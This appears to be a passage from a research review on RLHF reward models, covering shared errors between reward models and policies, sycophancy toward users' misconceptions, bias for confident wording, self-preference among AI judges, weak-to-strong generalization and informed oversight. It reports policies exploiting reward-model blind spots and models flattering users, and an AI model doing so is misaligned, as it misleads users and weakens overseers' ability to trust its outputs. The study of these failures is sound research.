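| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 81.3 | 69.9 |

Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 7 or 7.5 points on factuality. In mathematics, model family mattered more than size, and the reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen beat both 70-billion-parameter reward models. Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics, so the reward model appears to inherit abilities from the model it was built on. The factuality results fit this explanation, although a larger model also follows a text more accurately, which helps it spot errors that can be found without outside knowledge.

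This supports part of step 3, since the starting model's knowledge seems to carry over to the reward model. It also suggests that a developer who wants a better-informed reward model should start from the best-informed model available, which may not be the policy's own checkpoint.

The preference data had an even larger effect. Among reward models initialized from Tulu SFT, the best one trained on Tulu data scored 74.3 on factuality, and the best one trained on Skywork data scored 62.9. Among those initialized from Llama Instruct, the scores were 75.4 and 62.5. The pretrained knowledge was the same in every case, so the Skywork comparisons were evidently less effective at training the reward models to use it, or to find this kind of error.

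### Does a small reward model hold back a large policy?

The knowledge gap should be largest when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. In the Skywork-V2 series, the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained all four policies about as well as the one with 8 billion. But those policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and ArmoRM measured general quality.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for larger policies, with separate scores for knowledge benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct averaged 71.1 on those benchmarks before PPO. Training it with each of five conventional reward models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, lowered the average to between 65.0 and 69.2. The 72-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 69.1, so making the reward model larger than the policy did not prevent the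 loss.

Their own reward model, POLAR, raised the average to 73.7 with only 1.8 billion parameters. Unlike the others, it takes a reference answer as input and scores how closely the policy's response matches it. It also had extra pretraining in detecting whether two responses came from the same model. To separate the two effects, Dou and colleagues tested versions of the small reward model on an 8-billion-parameter policy, InternLM3, that started at 60.9 on the knowledge benchmarks. The policy finished at 60.4 with an ordinary reward model, 63.0 with one that used references, and 64.4 with one that also had the extra pretraining, so most of the improvement came from the references. A small reward model can therefore improve a much larger policy if its input contains facts missing from its weights.

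Conversely, matching the base model and its size doesn't guarantee good scoring. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built both the policies and reward models from Llama 2 7B and trained them for answering questions from the website Stack Exchange. They made ten versions of each and ran RLHF with every pairing. Beyond a certain point, improving either model no longer improved the result.

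To find out why, they had two of the policies answer 1,000 questions and asked people which answer was better. The best reward model disagreed with the people on 35% to 40% of the pairs, even though it did well on the standard test set. Removing the questions that produced disagreements improved RLHF's results, which suggests that the wrong scores had been harming training.

Some of that disagreement is unavoidable. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons, and two competent answers to a programming question can be hard to rank. Lu and colleagues also don't separate factual mistakes from matters of taste. But their result shows that two models with the same pretrained base can still be badly matched.

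### What this means for step 3

A direct test of step 3 would use two reward models that differed only in whether their pretraining had included certain facts, such as Marten's birth year. Both would learn from the same comparisons and train copies of the same policy, which would already have learned those facts. The test would measure how often each copy stated the facts correctly and how often it made up others. An average over nine tasks or another reward model's score can't replace these measurements.

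The PPO runs give a developer with a set-up like Ai2's good reason to train the reward model from the policy's own checkpoint, on prompts like those that PPO will use. They only weakly support Touvron and colleagues' explanation, because the less successful reward models came from the same pretrained base and were better at picking out the policy's good answers. Kang and colleagues' results with a standard reward model also show that a developer cannot assume a reward model trained from the policy's checkpoint will catch the policy's false statements.

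## Does a shared origin give the two models the same mistaken beliefs?

Starting the reward model from the policy's checkpoint gives it the policy's errors as well as its facts. Suppose one of the few web pages about Elsa Marten misprints her birth year as 1891 instead of 1887, and pretraining leaves the policy with a stable belief in the wrong year. A reward model from the same checkpoint learned from the same page. If it uses what it learned, it will do more harm than a reward model that ignores the year, because it will score 1891 above 1887 and training will make the policy's occasional correct drafts even rarer.

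A shared origin is more useful against guesses than against mistaken beliefs. A related reward model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the policy, so it can learn to give low scores to claims that fall in those gaps, as Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model did.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the policy believes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and two judges are each wrong about 100 of the 1,000. A related judge shares 80 of the policy's false beliefs, so it can catch the other 20 but must also reject 20 true claims. An unrelated judge shares only 30, so it can catch 70 but must also reject 70 true claims.

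The table shows what happens if the policy learns to leave out every claim the judge rejects. As in the quiz, removing a false claim gains 3 points and removing a true one loses 2.

| Claims removed | False claims removed | True claims removed | Share of remaining claims that are false | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the related judge rejects | 20 | 20 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Those the unrelated judge rejects | 70 | 70 | 3.5% | 70 |
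| Those that two unrelated judges both reject | 49 | 5.4 | 5.4% | 136 |

The unrelated judge removes more than three times as many false claims, but half of the claims it rejects are true. This is because the policy and the judge are wrong equally often, so each is right in half of their disagreements. Relying on a single unrelated judge helps here only because the penalty for a false claim is larger than the reward for a true one.

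Two unrelated judges are much more reliable when they agree, and about 90% of the claims they both reject are false. But that figure depends on the judges making their errors independently, so the actual benefit depends on how much different models' errors overlap.

### Leanings that survive preference training

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that preference training does not replace everything a reward model absorbed in pretraining. Beliefs it shares with the policy can therefore still matter. They studied ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored words from lists that psychologists use to measure values. One list contains words for "agency", such as freedom and success, and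 for "communion", such as love and family.

Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based reward models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones. The probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave these words already differed in the same direction.

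To see how much preference data would close the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. When they varied the amount of data, substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from the Llama-based one at about 106,000 comparisons, the most they tested.

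They also found a large gap between two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that had been trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this method may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

These experiments measured values, which have no correct answer, rather than false beliefs. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons might have been enough to remove a leaning toward certain values. A false belief about an obscure person like Marten is probably harder to remove, because perhaps none of the comparisons mentions that person, while thousands can bear on whether freedom matters more than love.

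### A preference for familiar text

Reward models also tend to favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how reward models with different bases ranked them. All the reward models scored the same responses, so differences in response quality could not explain the different rankings. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked responses from their own base model or its lineage higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data.

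A reward model's preference for the policy's text affects training only if it favours some of the policy's responses over others. PPO and best-of-N compare those responses with one another, so a fixed bonus for all of them would have no effect.

Research on AI judges gives a reason to expect that models with a shared origin will share mistaken beliefs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B compare news summaries, and found that each favoured its own. GPT-4 also told its own summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the preference grew with the ability. They could not establish that recognition caused the preference, and Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when they swapped the order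 of the summaries.

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, by preferring text that it finds predictable. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's responses, but never their own. Responses received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three judges. On average, judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated family effect by 61%, although the analysis does not prove that predictability caused the preference.

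If it did, the same mechanism could keep false beliefs from being corrected. A model that believes Marten was born in 1891 assigns that year a higher probability than 1887, so a related judge that favours probable text would tend to favour the draft with the wrong year.

The family effect does not appear everywhere. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used frontier models to grade responses from several model families, including their own, and found no strong tendency for the models to grade their own family more leniently.

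### When the judge has made the same mistake

Preferring one's own answer is reasonable if the answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified from harmful preference. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Better problem-solvers were generally better judges, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, it was right 97% of the time.

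But when Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often than weaker models did. Judges did this less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

In these tests the judge and the author were the same model, the closest possible relationship. A reward model trained separately might accept fewer of the policy's errors. Chen and colleagues also did not separate guesses from stable beliefs, and some of the mathematical errors were probably slips in reasoning. Even so, the results make it plausible that a closely related judge would share 80 of the policy's 100 false beliefs.

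### How alike are the errors of unrelated models?

Two models' errors are still correlated when the models come from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

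Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But on the second leaderboard, agreement was also 6.6 percentage points higher when models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for these factors.

These results suggest a rough estimate for the illustration. If an unrelated judge also got half of the policy's 100 missed questions wrong, and chose the same wrong answer as the policy on 60% of those, it would share 30 of the policy's errors. The estimate depends on the assumption of one half, and developers' names can be misleading about whether two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and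 colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Overlapping errors also distort grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of two models by how much more their answers agreed than chance would predict given their accuracy. Nine judge models then graded free-text answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

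Goel and colleagues also had small models label examples for 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on those labels. The larger models improved more on tasks where their initial errors differed from those of the small model. They also correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the small model got right but a version of the larger model trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of these successes could be due to random variation between training runs, but they suggest that a small model can supply knowledge a larger one lacks. The larger models were imitating labels rather than maximising a reward, so the result applies only indirectly to RLHF.

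This advantage may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues found, across 130 models, that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as accuracy rose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistaken beliefs. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives all three models an error in the same direction even if they reached their forecasts independently.

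### Reward models that differ in their pretraining seed

Models from different companies differ in many ways at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of the pretraining run. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned five reward models from each pretrained model, again changing only the seed. For each task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

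The reward models differed more when the researchers used one of them to choose the best of several responses. Models from the same pretraining run as that one tended to overrate the chosen response too, while those from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. Fine-tuning with a new seed therefore left in place many of the errors that came with a shared pretraining run.

The researchers next combined the scores of five reward models into an ensemble and used it for best-of-N selection among summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen summaries beat those of the original policy 90% of the time when the five models came from different pretraining runs, and 87.3% when they came from the same run. With a single reward model, the figure was 85.3%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have missed errors it shared with the smaller models.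 But a separate language model, used as a judge, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models.

Each run used only a sample of web text, so a page with a misprint about Marten could appear in one run's sample and be missing from another's. The misprint would not lead a reward model from the run without the page to favour 1891, but that model might not have learned that 1887 was correct either. Averaging reward models from the two runs would weaken the false preference without supplying the right year.

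Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models does not remove errors that every member makes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to write summaries that agreed with the source article, ensembles helped little. Every member gave high scores to short summaries with few numbers, so the policy learned to leave details out. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training with the ensemble. Changing how the scores were combined made little difference, even when the method penalised disagreement between members.

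The experiment shows that reward models from one pretraining run share errors. It does not measure how many of the policy's errors a related reward model would miss, because the policies came from separate pretraining runs.

### Related, unrelated or both?

An unrelated reward model has disadvantages besides its own errors. It may encode facts that the policy lacks, in which case its scores may not reflect which questions the policy can only guess at. It may also train the policy poorly for reasons unrelated to truth, as the Llama Instruct reward models did with the Tulu policy.

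A developer choosing between reward models could start with the policy's false statements. Sampling the policy repeatedly, as Tan and colleagues did, would roughly separate guesses from stable errors. Each reward model would then score drafts that include the false statement, correct it, or leave the detail out. It would also need to score true statements against plausible false alternatives, because a reward model can catch many errors by rejecting almost everything.

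If most of the errors are guesses and the related reward model scores them below drafts that omit the detail, the developer has little reason to replace it. An unrelated reward model is worth considering if many errors are stable and it ranks the corrected versions above them much more often than the related one does. A mixture is worth the extra compute if its reward models catch different errors and seldom reject the same true statements. The developer would still have to train a copy of the policy with each option to see which produces the best results.

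The best choice of reward model may change as models grow. Tan and colleagues found that a larger share of errors are stable in bigger models, which weakens the case for a related reward model. But the errors of unrelated models also seem to become more alike as accuracy improves, so switching to an unrelated reward model may help less. If every available model has learned that Marten was born in 1891, combining them won't correct the date without outside evidence, such as her birth record.

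## Does a reward model's score reflect what the model knows?

Suppose the reward model's weights contain Elsa Marten's true birth year, 1887. The ranking loss trains the reward model to agree with labellers, so the year affects its score only as far as it helps predict their choices. The score may therefore not favour 1887 over 1891, contrary to step 4 of the Llama 2 argument.

### How labels can teach a knowledgeable model to reward a false date

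Imagine that labellers look up the year in 20% of comparisons and then always choose the draft that has it right. The rest of the time they choose the more confident draft four times out of five, or pick at random if both drafts are equally confident. With enough comparisons like these, the score differences approach the log odds of the labellers' choices:

| Draft A | Draft B | Labellers choose A | Score of A minus score of B |
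|---|---|---|---|
| "born in 1887" | "born in 1891" | 60% | 0.41 |
| "born in 1887" | "possibly born in 1891" | 84% | 1.66 |
| "born in 1891" | "possibly born in 1887" | 64% | 0.58 |

The reward model uses its knowledge here. If it couldn't tell the years apart, it would predict 74% in both of the last two rows. Knowing the year moves its scores in the right direction, but not far enough to rank a hedged truth above a confident falsehood. That would require labellers to check more than 37.5% of comparisons. If they never checked, knowing the year would have no effect on the score.

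These labels don't harm a policy that has learned the year is 1887, because it scores best by stating the year plainly. But a policy that is unsure also scores best by stating a year plainly, whichever year it picks.

Real datasets may contain no comparisons about Marten, so her biography's score depends on what the reward model learned from other people's. Labellers know many famous dates. On those, a reward model that favours true dates and one that favours dates labellers would accept make the same predictions, and the two differ only on someone like Marten. (Research on eliciting latent knowledge studies this ambiguity in its general form.)

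### When the user is wrong

Labellers have a reason to prefer a false answer when the user already believes it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval by telling users what they want to hear. They tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. A language model wrote 4,096 replies agreeing with the user, and a different reward model picked the best one. Claude 2's reward model scored that reply higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply above that correction 45% of the time.

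Neither figure measures unused knowledge alone. The brief corrections gave no details, so they may have scored lower because they were unhelpful. The hard misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated as relatively likely to be true, so the reward model may have lacked the knowledge to recognize them as false.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on step 4. They put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this preface, best-of-N selection by the same reward model produced more truthful replies. The preface contained no facts about the misconceptions, so the reward model apparently had knowledge that its ordinary score did not fully use. However, the user was wrong in every misconception prompt, so a reward model that simply penalised agreement would also have selected more truthful replies. The ordinary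 reward model also left plenty of room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, its choice from 4,096 replies was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a cleaner test on five public reward models. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the right answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. A Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B had the lowest rate, an older model had the highest, and Ai2's model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reached 58%.

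In these cases the score favored the right answer until the user disagreed. Part of the effect may be sensitivity to any change in the prompt, since the smallest Skywork model stopped preferring the right answer in 16% of cases even when the user had suggested that answer. But it followed a wrong suggestion much more often, in 43% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the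 user was appropriate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such labels produce a reward that favours agreement. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair each response that agrees with each that corrects it, and average the log odds that labellers prefer the agreeing one:

B = E[ log( P(agreeing preferred) / P(correcting preferred) ) ].

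If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers and the reward model fits them perfectly, agreeing responses get a higher average score exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even if most labellers prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. Suppose they prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 95% of the time in the tenth, where the false claim is dangerous. Then B is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so corrections score higher on average.

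For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues then scored 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the policy's answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the misconception. For example, a labeler who believes that Marten was born in 1891 will prefer the draft that says so.

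A reward model could also favor the user's claim because it treats the claim as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes this argument about chat models, which deferred to an external source more often than to the user when the two backed different wrong answers. Flattery would not easily explain that result. Giving the user's claim some weight would also be reasonable, since a user who asks about an obscure botanist may well have read something that wasn't in the model's training data. But the reward models in the test by Fein and colleagues stopped preferring answers they had ranked first, so on this account they gave the user's claim too much weight.

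### A preference for confident wording

Reward models also respond to how confident an answer sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from a standard benchmark and added a random confidence rating to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the high rating, even when the response was the worse of its original pair. They also scored the worse response above the better one much more often when the worse response had a high rating and the better one had a low rating.

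The models they tested included ArmoRM, which Shang and colleagues used in place of human judgement. Its scores would therefore be a poor way to tell whether training had made a policy overconfident.

Leng and colleagues fixed much of the problem without new human labels. They fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

loss = −log σ( r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) ),

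where "high" and "low" are the confidence ratings added to each response. This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. Afterwards it preferred low ratings on rejected responses, and it ranked responses without ratings about as well as before. Policies trained with the corrected reward models stated confidence that better matched their accuracy. The method does treat "rejected" as if it meant "wrong", though, and a true biography can lose a comparison because it is dull.

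Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

They then tried to remove the bias from inside the network. They averaged the internal representations of hedged answers and of direct ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. Before the final layer computed the score, they subtracted from each representation h the part that lay along p:

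h_new = h − (p · h) p.

After this change, every reward model scored the direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged wording higher on questions where it hadn't. So these reward models contained information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it.

The same technique gave mixed results on explicit confidence ratings. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence rating a reward model preferred and whether it had the answer right. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B, where the removed direction evidently also carried useful information. Removing a direction for agreement with the user failed too, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions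 without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other trade-offs.

### Learning from a labeller who knows less

The most optimistic case for step 4 is that labels only need to point towards truth, and a knowledgeable model will do the rest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

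PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, PGR is 0.5.

When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks. In reward modelling on OpenAI's own ChatGPT comparisons, large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Adding a loss term that reinforced the large model's own confident predictions raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the two models differed most in size, but no method worked in every setting.

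Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling did worst, but some of their results offer clues. When the gap between the two models was large, the large one improved at first but began to copy the small one's errors before it had gone through the data once. Stopping training at the best moment, which can only be identified with correct labels, added about 5 percentage points to the PGR. Training the large model to predict the text of the comparisons, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 points. Together these changes brought the PGR to 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. This suggests that the pretrained models had the relevant abilities but didn't represent the quality of a chatbot's reply prominently enough for weak labels to bring it out.

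Part of the explanation may be that "correct" in the reward-modelling task meant agreeing with human labellers, whose choices are noisy and depend partly on taste. Pretraining can teach a model when someone was born, but much less about which of two replies a particular group of contractors will prefer. The 10% therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's factual knowledge the score reflects.

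Burns and colleagues came closer to testing this in a further experiment on some of the language tasks. They fine-tuned a model on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a simple classifier on its internal representation. The classifier reached 78% accuracy, noticeably better than the model's own answers and not far below the 82% from fine-tuning on correct labels. After training on flawed labels, the network contained easily readable information about the correct answers that its output did not fully reflect.

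*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) later proved, for models that predict numbers, a minimum for how much a strong model improves on the weak model that labelled its training data. The strong model's error is lower by at least the amount its predictions differ from the weak labels. If the weak labels have an error of 0.20 and the strong model's predictions differ from them by 0.05 on the same measure, the strong model's error is at most 0.15. A reward model that predicted its labellers perfectly would be no more accurate than they are. If the labellers can't check facts, collecting more comparisons may therefore make the score reproduce their mistakes more closely.

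A developer could instead choose the labels more carefully. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful examples from unreliable labels to train reward models that grade individual steps of biological reasoning. For Marten's biography, a developer could similarly give more weight to comparisons in which the labeller had looked something up.

### Can models recognise their own errors?

All this matters only if the model has knowledge for the labels to bring out. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge if their own answers to questions were true or false. When the largest model gave "true" a probability above 50%, its answer was far more likely to be right than its answers were in general. The probabilities became more accurate when the prompt also included four other answers the model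 had sampled to the same question. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, most of the probabilities were close to 50%.

Models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own answers lie close to the boundary between what it classifies as valid and invalid. A reward model built from the policy's checkpoint could have the same difficulty.

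They also trained something close to a reward model by attaching a new output head and fine-tuning the network to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They made the labels by checking 30 sampled answers per question. On new trivia questions, the head separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with a score of 0.864 (0.5 is chance). So a single-number output can reflect much of what a network knows if the training labels depend on that knowledge. When trained on trivia alone, the head transferred unevenly to other tasks, scoring 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage.

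Later studies confirm both the signal and its limits. For example, Mason and Anand found the signal in tests of token probabilities, but Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answers.

Recognising that an answer is wrong is also different from explaining what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained single models to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. Each model therefore had the same knowledge available for all three tasks. They then compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement, and the second had the model write a critique of each answer and a person or program check how serious the flaw was.

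Using the silent judgement to choose summaries gave better results than using critiques, and the gap didn't shrink as the models grew. The silent judgement also did better on a logic task that involved finding values to satisfy a set of conditions. Critiques did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues conclude that large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words, but they note that the judgement may instead have relied on clues such as the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often had flaws.

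The critiques still helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. If a reward model could write a critique first and base its score on it, the labeller could at least see why one draft scored lower than another.

### Does it help to reason before scoring?

Many newer reward models write before they score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines a generative reward model as one that gives its score as text, often after a written assessment. A scalar reward model, like Llama 2's, outputs only a number. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a hybrid that writes criteria and an evaluation before a separate head computes the score from the network's internal representation.

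Writing before scoring gives the network more computation and lets it combine facts. Suppose a reward model only weakly associates Marten with her birth year, 1887, but has also learned that she graduated from university in 1908. If it writes out her age at graduation, 21 for the draft that says 1887 and 17 for the one that says 1891, it has evidence against 1891. A scalar model would have to make the same connection in a single pass through the network.

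On general benchmarks, reasoning before judging helps some models but not all. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and found the largest difference on subtle comparisons, where the models that didn't reason often relied on surface features. According to *Think Twice* (2025), generative models that write a critique first don't consistently beat scalar ones. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 64.3 on three benchmarks, while INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, averaged 78.8. The judge also scored below scalar models weaker than INF-ORM. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter scalar Skywork model averaged 83.2 on a slightly different set of benchmarks, while GPT-4o as a judge averaged 73.0.

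Those averages mix facts with style, safety and mathematics. Malik and colleagues report factuality separately, for the leading scorers of mid-2025:

| Scorer | Type | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar reward model | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| INF-ORM, built on Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar reward model | 74.1 | 69.9 |
| LMUnit, built on Qwen 2.5 72B | AI judge | 87.2 | 72.7 |
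| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 67.4 | 85.2 |

The two Gemini models, which Google designed to reason before they answer, were far ahead in mathematics, but both scored below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on factuality. One plausible reason is that a judge can work out the answer to a mathematics problem step by step, but it can't derive a birth year it has never read. But the scorers also differ in size, base model and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A scorer that judged responses similarly to the AI judges that labelled them would also have had an advantage.

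A controlled test would train a scalar and a generative reward model from one checkpoint on the same comparisons, then score true and false claims about people as obscure as Marten. It would also need a separate check of which of those facts the checkpoint could recall. Reasoning could help with the facts it can recall, but for the rest it would be more likely to produce a convincing justification for the wrong year.

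Reasoning also does not fix the problem with labels. If developers reward a generative reward model for reaching the labeller's verdict, it can learn to write arguments for whatever labellers tend to prefer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for sound reasoning. Rewarding only the reasoning led the model to give verdicts that contradicted what it had just written. A reward model trained this way could explain correctly that Marten was born in 1887 and still give the higher score to the draft that says 1891.

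## How is this related to eliciting latent knowledge?

A reward model that encodes Elsa Marten's birth year can still score the wrong year higher than the right one. Alignment researchers were working on a general form of this problem years before Llama 2. They asked how to train an AI system on someone's judgements when the system has information the judge lacks.

### Informed oversight

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, posed the problem of informed oversight. An overseer trains an agent by scoring its actions. Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent can fail, because the agent may know something about its own action that the overseer doesn't.

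*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, gives a condition under which training works. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y, and B(y) the reward the overseer gives it. Training works if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, meaning that the agent cannot predict any error in it. Then, given what the agent knows, the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value.

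This condition is more exact than the one in the Llama 2 paper. It requires only that the policy can't tell in which direction the score is wrong, so the reward model can make mistakes or lack some of the policy's knowledge. If both models consider 1887 and 1891 equally likely, equal scores for the two drafts meet the condition. But if the policy knows the year is 1887, it could predict that equal scores overrate the 1891 draft. A larger reward model helps only if its extra knowledge covers what the policy knows.

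An overseer could in principle use all the agent's information by watching its thought processes, as jessicat notes, but would then have to understand how the agent works. Starting the reward model from the policy's checkpoint is an easier way to try to use that information. It copies the policy's weights, but not what the policy looks up or works out while writing a response.

### The guarded vault

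Christiano returned to the problem five years later with two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), they imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would like.

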